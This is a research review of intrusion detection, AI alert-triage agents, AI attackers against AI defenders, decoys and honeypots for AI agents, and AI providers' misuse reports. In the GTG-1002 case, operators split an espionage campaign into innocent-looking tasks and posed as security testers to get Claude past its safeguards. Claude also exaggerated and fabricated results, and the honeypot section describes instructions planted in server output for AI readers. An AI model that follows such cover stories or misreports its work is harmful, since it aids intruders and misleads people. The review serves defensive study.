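Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, built one of the best-known systems of this kind. It searches the graph for suspicious steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and connects them where information flows from one to the next. It then sorts the connected steps into seven stages, from initial compromise to covering tracks. Each stage receives a severity s, which is 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high, 10 for critical and 1 if nothing happened. The score for the whole chain is

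s₁^1.1 × s₂^1.2 × … × s₇^1.7,

so later stages count slightly more.

HOLMES multiplies the severities of the steps, so a combination scores far higher than any single step. At the firm, a high-severity data theft alone would score about 28. With three medium-severity steps before it (the login, the password file and the connection to the manager's computer), the score would be about 36,000. But if all four steps were low-severity, the score would be only 49. Even seven low-severity steps, one in each stage, would score 891, below the alarm threshold of 1,378 that Milajerdi and colleagues used in a live test. HOLMES can therefore detect an attack by combining moderately suspicious steps, but it would miss one made entirely of steps its designers graded as low-severity.

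The first test used nine attacks that professional testers had carried out on seven machines. The highest score for harmless activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was 608, so a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. The researchers could find that threshold only because they already knew the scores.

The live test was fairer because the researchers set the threshold beforehand and did not know what attacks to expect. Over two weeks, they observed no missed attacks. The false alarms came from system administrators logging in remotely, as the firm's IT contractor might. Another two weeks of purely harmless activity produced no false alarms.

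HOLMES ran on one server with eight processor cores and 150 GB of memory. Milajerdi and colleagues estimated that such a server could handle hundreds of machines, although adding machines shortens the history it can keep in memory.

### Why near-perfect scores did not hold up

Most later detectors apply machine learning to the same kind of graph. Their developers usually test them on E3, E5 and OpTC, which are recordings of simulated attacks that DARPA published between 2018 and 2020. Many developers reported near-perfect results. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, conclude that these detectors are "nowhere near ready for real-world use".

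One reason is how researchers decided what counted as malicious. Bilot and Pasquier describe a manual check of DARPA's attack descriptions against the logs. It found only 41 to 123 malicious items (processes, files and connections), where earlier studies had labelled thousands as malicious. Some of those studies had counted everything within two links of a malicious item.

Moon and colleagues report that a detector called ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one data set, and only seven of them, about one in 142, were for items labelled as malicious. The usual scoring method still gives the detector a precision of 93.8%, because it counts labelled items near an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms near a labelled item.

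Information about the right answers also leaked into the tests. Moon and colleagues examined nine published detectors and found that four had used the labels of the test data to choose the final version of the model or its alarm threshold. A company couldn't do this because it doesn't know in advance which events are attacks. The researchers measured the effect with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. In four sets of 40 trained models, removing this advantage lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. The score for Orthrus, one of the detectors that Bilot and Pasquier had rated near-perfect, fell from 0.53 to 0.28 on the CADETS recording from E3.

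At a score of 0.28, an analyst who read Orthrus's results for CADETS from the most suspicious down would have to examine 1,228 items on average before reaching at least one from every attack. On another recording, CLEARSCOPE, the average was only 15. Results this uneven make it hard to predict how well a detector would work on a new network.

There are also very few attacks to learn from. CADETS contains only three, so a detector that finds them all could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, even if the attacks were independent. Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) explains that real logs often consist of repeated harmless activity, and that high-quality attack logs are difficult to collect at scale.

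Attacks are also easier to detect in the recordings than in real life. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, found that much of the harmless activity was easy to recognise because it came from scripts that repeated at predictable intervals. The attacks were often conspicuous because they involved behaviour that had never appeared in training. Both effects raised the scores of every detector tested.

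Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* with a deliberately crude rule that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. On all four of their main recordings, the rule struck a better balance between missed attack processes and false alarms than every machine-learning detector they tried. A rule like this would probably miss the intruder at the accountancy firm, who could do everything with programs already on the computers. The detectors' success on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that they would notice such an intruder.

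Missing log data limits how much a more sophisticated detector can help. In the CADETS recording, only 24% of the descriptive fields that Guerra and colleagues checked were filled in. The FiveDirections recording included the launch command for only 3.1% of processes. In Theia, 87% of the fields were filled in, and it was the only recording on which their own, more elaborate model clearly ranked attacks better than the other machine-learning detectors did. Better logs may therefore improve detection more than a better model would.

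Overall accuracy can mislead even when the labels are sound. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested classifiers that read individual Windows commands, using training data with 15 harmless commands for each malicious one. A classifier that called everything harmless would be about 94% accurate on that data. Two standard classifiers reached 98.7% and 99.3% accuracy but caught only 50% and 58% of documented commands from Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group. The study's system caught 94% but wrongly flagged 10% of harmless commands, which would be far too many on a working network.

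### Results on company networks

In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five provenance detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. The researchers work at Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese technology company Tencent. One of them, Ding Li of Peking University, had helped develop NodLink, one of the five detectors. The table shows results for one cloud machine on the first day of an attack that hijacked more than 2,000 such machines to mine cryptocurrency.

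| Detector | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 86.2% | 18.5% |
| Magic | 39.5% | 51.4% |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 52.4% |
| Flash | 0.35% | 4.3% |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 0.004% |

Magic and Kairos did worse than chance at these settings, because they flagged a larger share of harmless items than of malicious ones. Orthrus raised only 18 alarms, half of them correct, which might have been enough to start an investigation. NodLink did well because the attackers had used encoded commands, which were rare on that machine. That signal would be missing if an intruder used ordinary commands.

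NodLink also wrongly flagged nearly 40,000 items in one day on one machine. A few programs had run thousands of times, so the false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs, and the correct alarms came from 112. If the software had grouped repeated runs, about a quarter of the programs on the analyst's list would have been malicious. The list would still be long for one machine, but a person could work through it.

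In a second case, an intruder had been stealing information since before anyone installed a detector, so the training data already contained the attack. NodLink still caught about 95% of the malicious processes because the intruder's activity was rare compared with normal work, and it raised about 1,500 false alarms in the day. The other four systems caught between none and a quarter of the malicious processes.

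Normal work on real machines is also less regular than in the DARPA recordings. In E3, over 96% of processes had mostly familiar activity, with new entries making up less than a fifth of their logs. On a real machine that Xiao and colleagues examined, about 65% of processes had mostly familiar activity, and about a fifth did nothing familiar. On one computer whose activity changed daily, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items during a week without attacks. Grouping similar processes and discarding the most common ones reduced the share of harmless items that NodLink flagged from about 25% to about 10%.

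A detector trained on one machine also worked worse on another, so a company might have to train and maintain many versions. Computing time need not be the main obstacle. Flash, the fastest of the five, trained on a graph of about a million points and arrows in 34 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor, not counting the time to prepare the logs and build the graph. Some of the others took orders of magnitude longer.

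### Language models as alert investigators

Researchers are now testing whether language models can decide which alerts matter. A model can search the logs for more evidence, as a human analyst would, instead of scoring only what the detector provides. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested this with 7,542 questions about simulated attacks, whose answers were spread over 57 tables of logs. The best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1.

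*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, could find the attacks in the DARPA recordings directly. On the E3 recordings, an average of 89% of what the models flagged was malicious. This fell to 61% on the noisier E5 recordings, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.008% to 0.128%.

Even these results overstate how well a model would do at a company. Complete logs are too long for a model to read, so the researchers extracted a period around each known attack, with an equal stretch of harmless activity before and after. A company would not know which period to extract, and most periods would contain no attack.

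Tsegai and colleagues, from two American universities and Google, tested GPT-4.1 on the decision that analysts make most often, whether to close an alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave the model a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The model could search the rest of the logs. The researchers tried five ways of using it, from a single quick look to repeated investigation and self-checking.

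The quick look did best, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst method closed 70.2%. More computing did not help. The quick look used about 5,000 tokens per alert, and the worst method used more than 33,000. At 20,000 alerts a day, the quick look would use about 100 million tokens daily, as many as AISI allows for one full run on The Last Ones.

In the records of these investigations, the model tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless. Under one method, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking the model to review its own decision also made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

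Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these errors. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning. A third decides between them or asks for more evidence. It needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same model, AIDA closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. AIDA did almost as well in a smaller test with Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough for many organisations to run themselves.

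The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it appears. The researchers designed AIDA after studying mistakes on the same alerts used in the test. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the rest, since 220 of the 225 came from two rules about web-server errors that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Flagging only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nearly all the attack alerts concerned scanning for weaknesses, so the test provides little evidence about detecting credential theft, lateral movement or data theft.

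Attacks also made up 18% of the sample. AIDA wrongly passed on about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or a little over 1%. At that rate, analysts would receive more than 200 false alarms from 20,000 harmless alerts a day, perhaps on days with no real attack.

A model can reach a correct decision without investigating anything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) warns of "alert parroting", in which an agent repeats the contents of the alert without finding new evidence. On its 794 test cases, agents therefore get credit only for concrete findings that go beyond the alert.

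The most relevant test for long attacks is *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Legion Security. It simulated two businesses with thousands of employees and planted 74 kinds of attack in their logs, 26 of them lasting several days. It also added harmless late-night sessions, logins from abroad, bulk file copying and clusters of failed logins, much like the innocent activity that could hide the intruder at the accountancy firm. The company designed the test itself, but the agents followed common published designs, and the results did little to promote the company.

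The agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses, domains and other traces that identified the attack, but only 61% to 72% of the traces they reported were correct. A team that blocked everything they reported would cut off a lot of legitimate activity. For attacks lasting hours, the agents reached about 97% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach. For attacks lasting days, they reached 86% in one simulated company and 91% in the other, a smaller drop than the researchers had expected. Tripling the amount of misleading harmless activity made little difference.

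Every investigation in LEGION began with an alert that named an account or machine affected by a real attack, so the agents had a correct starting point. The accountancy firm would have one only if someone had already picked out the right alert from all the others.

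## Experiments that set AI attackers against active defences

The agents in LEGION investigated attacks that were already over. On a working network, a defender can change passwords or disconnect a machine while the intruder is still inside, and the intruder can respond. A cyber range without defenders, such as Zero Energy, overstates an attacker's chances because stolen passwords keep working and the agent can continue until its budget runs out.

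Even a small chance of detection at each attempt adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent fails at one attempt in five but can retry as often as it likes. Without a defender, it will always finish a 32-step chain eventually. If every attempt carries an independent 5% chance that a defender will notice the agent and expel it, it will finish only about 13% of the time.

With a defender present, evaluators can also measure how long it takes to detect the attacker, how much longer it takes to contain the attack, and how many machines the attacker controls by then.

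### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules and isolate machines. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own equipment.

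The researchers used two networks from an open-source test platform and two more realistic scenarios from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. Each attack on the open-source networks lasted an hour. In the more realistic scenarios, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a plan of the network, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker had to discover the internal network. For the two smaller tests, the table shows the results when one defender controlled every machine.

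| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 hosts in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Military scenario | 16 hosts in about 48 h | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

The 16 hosts in the military scenario include some outside the 15 that the researchers had planned for.

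The researchers summarise the results as attacker success of 41% to 100% on undefended test networks and 0% to 55% on defended ones, but these percentages combine different measures. The 41% is the share of flags that Opus 4.6 captured across eight test networks, while the 100% refers to complete control of a network. The 55% appears to be the six hosts compromised in the defended enterprise scenario divided by the eleven compromised without a defender. As a share of all 13 hosts, it would be 46%.

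The 0% to 55% range also leaves out the less successful defences. When a single defender protected only one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. On the 30-machine network, the attacker captured about as many flags as it did with no defender, because the other web servers had the same weakness. The range also leaves out alias2-mini's enterprise run, in which the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts.

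The defenders achieved the zeros on the 30-machine network by setting firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which would probably have shut out a real company's staff and customers too. The researchers counted only captured flags and hosts, so defenders were not penalised for shutting down the services they were protecting. One Opus 4.6 defender in charge of all 30 machines cost $1.31 in model fees, while a separate defender on each machine cost $63 in total and did no better.

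### How monitoring tools decided the outcome

In the enterprise scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender changed the passwords across the company's domain, the group of accounts and machines that administrators manage centrally. It also blocked more than 6,000 login attempts. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools, found a new administrator password in the recorded commands, and used it to take over the domain.

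The defender made the attack take almost three times as long and cut the number of hosts taken by 45%, but it still lost the network. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), another test of AI attackers against an AI defender, counts an attack as a compromise if the intruder gains domain-level privileges or spreads to at least three hosts. The enterprise attack would meet both conditions.

The longer time is better evidence than the lower host count that the defender helped. In an earlier undefended session, the attacker also took only six hosts, because some workstations crashed, but that session ended after about five hours, compared with twelve with a defender. However, each model defended each scenario only once, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* acknowledges that results this variable call for repeated runs.

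Monitoring tools attract attackers because they hold records from across the network and can sometimes run commands on the machines they watch. The researchers report that the attacker used these tools against the network in three of four experiments. Better logs help a defender connect the steps of an attack, but anyone who breaks into the logging system can learn from them too. A company that adds detailed monitoring needs to protect those tools at least as well as its other systems and keep passwords out of the logs.

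Monitoring worked as intended in the military scenario. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, from more than 4,000 alerts, and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for another six hours without taking over a host.

Comparing that zero with the 16 hosts taken without a defender is not a fair measure of the defender's effect, because the defended run was much shorter. The researchers ended it after less than seven hours, whereas the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take its 16 hosts. It took only three of them in its first session, which lasted just over four hours.

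The alias2-mini defender never detected the attacker and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was protecting, yet the attacker still took no hosts. The researchers credit the strong passwords and login limits already in place. Those protections may also explain part of Opus 4.6's success.

### The smaller defending model

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* presents alias2-mini as evidence that smaller, private models can defend competently against a leading model. Six of the nine authors work at Alias Robotics, and the model shares the Alias name, so they were almost certainly assessing their own company's product. The other three work at CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military scenarios.

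According to the abstract, alias2-mini detected the enterprise attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6. The times in the paper are about 20 minutes for alias2-mini and about two hours for Opus 4.6, which is a factor of six. Alias2-mini may not have found the attacker at all. It reacted to connections it classified as suspicious, and according to one of the paper's tables, its firewall rule blocked the monitoring software's own agents.

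The alias2-mini defender did not stop the attack. It launched 66 agents but changed no domain passwords, and the attacker controlled the domain after an hour and 44 minutes. At hour four, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine. The researchers note that they wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini, so it might have done more with instructions written for it.

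Alias2-mini got its best results on the two smaller networks, where it defended as well as Opus 4.6 but captured no flags as an attacker. Locking down known machines seems to take much less skill than attacking them. Even there, alias2-mini's fees were higher than Opus 4.6's in six of the eight defended set-ups.

The researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain difficult because better models will improve both attack and defence. But their own results suggest that the two need not improve together. Opus 4.6 is also now well behind the best attackers.

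### How visible the agents were

The researchers told the attacking agent to work quietly, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that the defender could easily notice it. They conclude that their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. A quieter agent might have had much longer before anyone responded.

In the lateral movement tests by Mamun and colleagues, the agents also left evidence that standard security tools can record. This evidence included repeated use of Windows' built-in command tool, attempts to read stored credentials, logins with stolen credentials and misuse of shared folders. Retries added to the activity, as one early task needed four attempts and another needed nine. A recorded event does not always raise an alarm, and the researchers left measuring which of these actions would raise one to future work.

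AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud system, which had the same detection tools as the live system. One basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. This was the simpler of AISI's monitoring tools, so the result is weak evidence about better ones. But it shows that an agent can find serious weaknesses without triggering a product that an organisation might rely on.

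*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report from the policy think tank IAPS, predicts that AI-run attacks will become far harder to detect than traditional ones. The noisy behaviour of agents in laboratory tests doesn't refute this, because most tests give an agent little reason to be quiet. An agent might be quieter if it had to avoid a defender or had been trained to evade detection.

No public test appears to have measured how quickly a human security team notices an AI attacker. The 32-minute reaction time in the military scenario was that of an AI defender that had been told to expect an attack and had nothing else to do. The Stanford-led test on a university network involved real IT staff, but they knew about the test and let suspicious actions through. A useful test would need a team doing its normal work without knowing when the attack would come, and a human attacker for comparison.

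### Why decoys produce clearer alarms

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A fake password or key works the same way on a smaller scale. Both can reduce false alarms, because using a decoy has few innocent explanations.

At the accountancy firm, the shared password file could include the login for a fake account. Opening the file, as the intruder does on Monday evening, proves nothing, but trying to log in with the fake account would be hard to explain as ordinary work. Suppose half of all attacks trigger such a decoy, compared with one harmless session in a million. A trigger is then 500,000 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless session. If one session in 100,000 is an attack, a single trigger raises the probability of an attack to about 83%, whereas ten of the weaker signals considered earlier raised it to only 37%.

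The false-positive rate in this example is invented, and a curious employee or an authorised tester could raise it considerably. Decoys also miss any intruder who doesn't touch them. They work best as a supplement to linking ordinary events.

Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, describe a long-standing trade-off between making a honeypot convincing and keeping it safe. A simple imitation is easy to recognise, but an intruder can use a real system to launch further attacks. Language models seemed to offer a way to avoid this trade-off, since they can generate convincing replies without a real system behind them.

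### Identifying the agent

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) was the first widely cited attempt to find AI attackers with decoy servers. The researchers put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet for about three months. In the text the servers returned, they hid instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. They also measured response times to rule out people who followed the instructions, because their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

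The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. At least one of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was more likely a person. The method also missed agents that ignored the hidden instructions, and the study covered only one type of remote login service on ten internet addresses. The results therefore show only how rare such attacks seemed in 2024 and early 2025, before frameworks like ARTEX existed.

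Because newer models are better at rejecting planted instructions, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that do not depend on such instructions in *Say Shibboleth*. Before the decoy releases what the agent is trying to obtain, such as a set of fake passwords, it requires the agent to provide information. It might ask for a written explanation of a change and compare the wording with samples from known models. Other checks reveal how the software around the model handles delays and secrets.

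The method picked the right model from 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. It identified the right harness from four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence. But the writing test picks the closest match among known models, so it could misidentify a new model as one of them.

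Pasquini and colleagues want defenders to use this information to track models and harnesses across attacks. A victim who knows which company's model was involved could also ask that company to search its records.

### Leading attackers away from the real system

Other researchers use decoys to keep an agent from reaching its target. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advertises a fake maintenance login on a web application. An agent that logs in finds an imitation computer. As the agent explores, a small language model generates new files and records, while ordinary software keeps them consistent, so a file looks the same when the agent opens it again.

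The AgentSnare experiment used four attacking models and 15 web applications, and gave each model three tries per application. Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application without a defence, and in none with AgentSnare. Half of the agents' actions went to AgentSnare's decoy, and about 90% of their claims of success relied on evidence from it.

Installing thirteen kinds of fixed decoy together before the attack made no difference, and the models still broke into 29 combinations. In most cases the agents ignored the decoys because they didn't fit what the agent was looking for, or dropped them after one or two checks.

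In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) had much less success with a decoy that also adapts to the attacker. Across eight agent frameworks, attacks succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with the decoy. Two of the frameworks accounted for six of the eight prevented attacks. Agents built on those two also gave the decoy their API key, the credential that identifies a customer to an AI provider, in a total of nine runs. Some of the other agents recognised the request as a trap, and one kept its key where its tools could not access it.

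AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real weakness open and depend on the agent choosing the decoy instead. This is a particular concern for AgentSnare, whose tests limited each agent to 200 actions. An agent allowed thousands might eventually go back to the real application.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, instead cut attackers off from the real system. Before any attack, two AI agents read the application's source code, predict where attackers will probe and plan decoys. Once a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a predicted weak point, a router sends everything they do from then on to an isolated copy of the application that contains no real secrets.

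The table compares the three systems. In AgentSnare's figures, a target counts as compromised if any of three tries succeeded, while the figures for the other two systems are based on single runs.

| Defence | Attacker | Compromised without it | Compromised with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoys | Four models | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | Four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight frameworks | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
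| Isolated copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated copy | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Isolated copy, new applications | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The ARTEX results are the most relevant to real intrusions, because criminals and spies have used that framework. Only 31 of its 40 defended runs on the first set of applications were valid. The others were invalid mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. None of the 51 valid runs across both sets ended in a compromise, but the true compromise rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

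ARTEX broke into the copy for 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX within six requests and half a minute. The defence also fed ARTEX false information. Across all its tests with decoys, including those of an extended version of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. Five of those 30 reports correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

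Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have protected the application equally well. Diversion lets defenders watch what the attacker does next, but it requires a complete second copy of the application. Returning attackers were also easy to recognise in the experiment, because each one had its own connection. On the internet, an attacker could change address and start again as an unknown visitor.

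The false-alarm test was similarly limited. In 117 runs, the router never diverted an automated visitor that followed links through the applications, but this visitor did not log in, search or upload files as customers do. Wrongly diverting a customer would be serious because the router never sends anyone back, so the customer could keep working in the copy without knowing it.

### What deception costs

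The defender's model fees are small in all these designs. Roh and colleagues spent a median of $2.00 to $2.40 and 7 to 16 minutes planning the decoys for each application, and the basic version made no further model calls during an attack. A version that also generated new decoys during the attack cost almost $2 more per run, without a statistically significant improvement.

AgentSnare has to generate material for as long as the agent keeps exploring. The AgentSnare paper estimates that this would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack with a leading commercial model, and up to $485 an hour if 32 agents attacked at once. The researchers' own small model runs on one graphics processor, with no fee per use, and replies in about 0.16 seconds even with 32 attackers. These figures exclude the cost of the processor and of the staff who maintain the decoys.

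In the AgentTrap tests, fixed decoys also made agents use more time and tokens, though 44 of 48 attacks succeeded. This matters most to someone attacking many organisations cheaply, who might give up on a target that takes too long.

An attacker who expects decoys may avoid them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which Rouxii, an AI penetration tester, correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. When AgentSnare's developers tested it against Rouxii, the agent broke into none of 15 applications, compared with three without the defence, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Rouxii was also more careful about what it reported. Of its claims of success, 78% rested on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for the same model without the warning about decoys.

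## Case reports from AI companies

Laboratory tests show what AI attackers can do in conditions set up by researchers. AI companies also have records of real attacks, and several now publish accounts of the misuse they find.

These accounts are hard to check because the company alone holds the full logs and decides which cases to publish. Anthropic, for example, describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as the most notable and novel, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. A dramatic case can also advertise the model's power and the company's vigilance.

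Every published case is an attack that the company caught, so the share it misses cannot be estimated from these cases, however many there are. Estimating that share would require a separate list of attacks. For example, if incident responders found 20 intrusions that had used a provider's model, and the provider had already detected 8 of them, its detection rate would be about 40%, provided those 20 were no easier or harder for it to detect than the rest. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison.

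### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into organisations. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the two figures. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* mentions at least 30 breaches.

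The attackers had built a framework around Claude. When an operator entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and assigned them to several Claude agents. The operators also posed as employees of security companies doing defensive testing, which gave the model an innocent explanation for the work.

Anthropic's report is unclear about where the framework kept the overall plan. In one passage, Claude divides up the attack. In another, the surrounding software tracks progress and Claude carries out individual tasks. This matters because only a provider whose model does the planning has a record of the whole attack.

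The agents surveyed several targets at once and, in one successful intrusion, mapped the victim's internal network without guidance. They found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. The operators could use the agents' notes to resume work after a break or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams. The vast majority of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

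People chose the targets. They also decided whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, but it doesn't explain how it counted the work. Two of its examples include timings. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%.

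Those timings leave out the work of building the framework, and Anthropic's estimate seems to leave it out too. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and that people did that work.

### How Anthropic noticed

The cover story and the small tasks worked for a while. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which fits the theory that a monitor needs several weak signs to tell an attack from legitimate testing. The company has not explained which signs those were or how many legitimate customers also show them. It also has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long the attackers went unnoticed.

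Anthropic then investigated for ten days, during which it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. An agent can find and exploit a weakness in one to four hours, so ten days is slow by comparison, though it may be quick for a case with 30 targets. Anthropic does not say how soon it banned the first account, or whether any victim had noticed the intruders before being warned.

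GTG-1002 was also close to a best case for monitoring by an AI provider, because all the AI work Anthropic describes ran on one company's service and continued for days.

Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gave no figures for how often these errors happened or how much time the group lost to them.

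### What the critics objected to

Published reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002, which is the main complaint in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

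Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn, a security specialist, who complained that outsiders could verify very little of it. Anthropic had not named the attackers' tools or explained how a victim's security team could recognise an AI agent on its network. BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and got no answer.

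Klein replied in the CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others under information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This let the recipients search their own networks, but excluded small organisations without such agreements. Because the group used common tools, some of the indicators might also have matched honest testers. Published indicators would have been more useful as evidence, because outsiders could have used them to test Anthropic's conclusions.

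Critics also thought that Anthropic had overstated how new and how autonomous the attack was. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) both cover experts' doubts about its autonomy. Beaumont pointed out that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up and which ones standard tools could have handled.

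Anthropic concedes much of this. It reports that the attackers used commodity tools and put their development work into connecting them. Klein called the campaign the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because Claude waited for human review between phases. His strongest claim is his estimate that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If he is right, the campaign was an important change even though none of its techniques were new. But Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind the estimate.

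Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest in the debate, because Meta had released open-weight models. His accusation has no bearing on whether the attack took place.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have used a private model that no American company monitored. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. They may also have preferred Claude because it was the better tool. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers campaigns in which Chinese propagandists also chose an American model, and OpenAI could not tell why.

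Klein said that Anthropic had linked the group to China through its infrastructure, behaviour and choice of targets. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that he could not disclose all the evidence.

### What has come out since

No victim or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the GTG-1002 campaign. MITRE has added it to its catalogue, but the entry seems to be based on Anthropic's account.

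In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic staff Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

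A monitor that counted techniques would therefore not have singled out GTG-1002. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because its agents linked the techniques into one continuous operation. This evidence from real cases supports the idea that a monitor has to examine how actions fit together.

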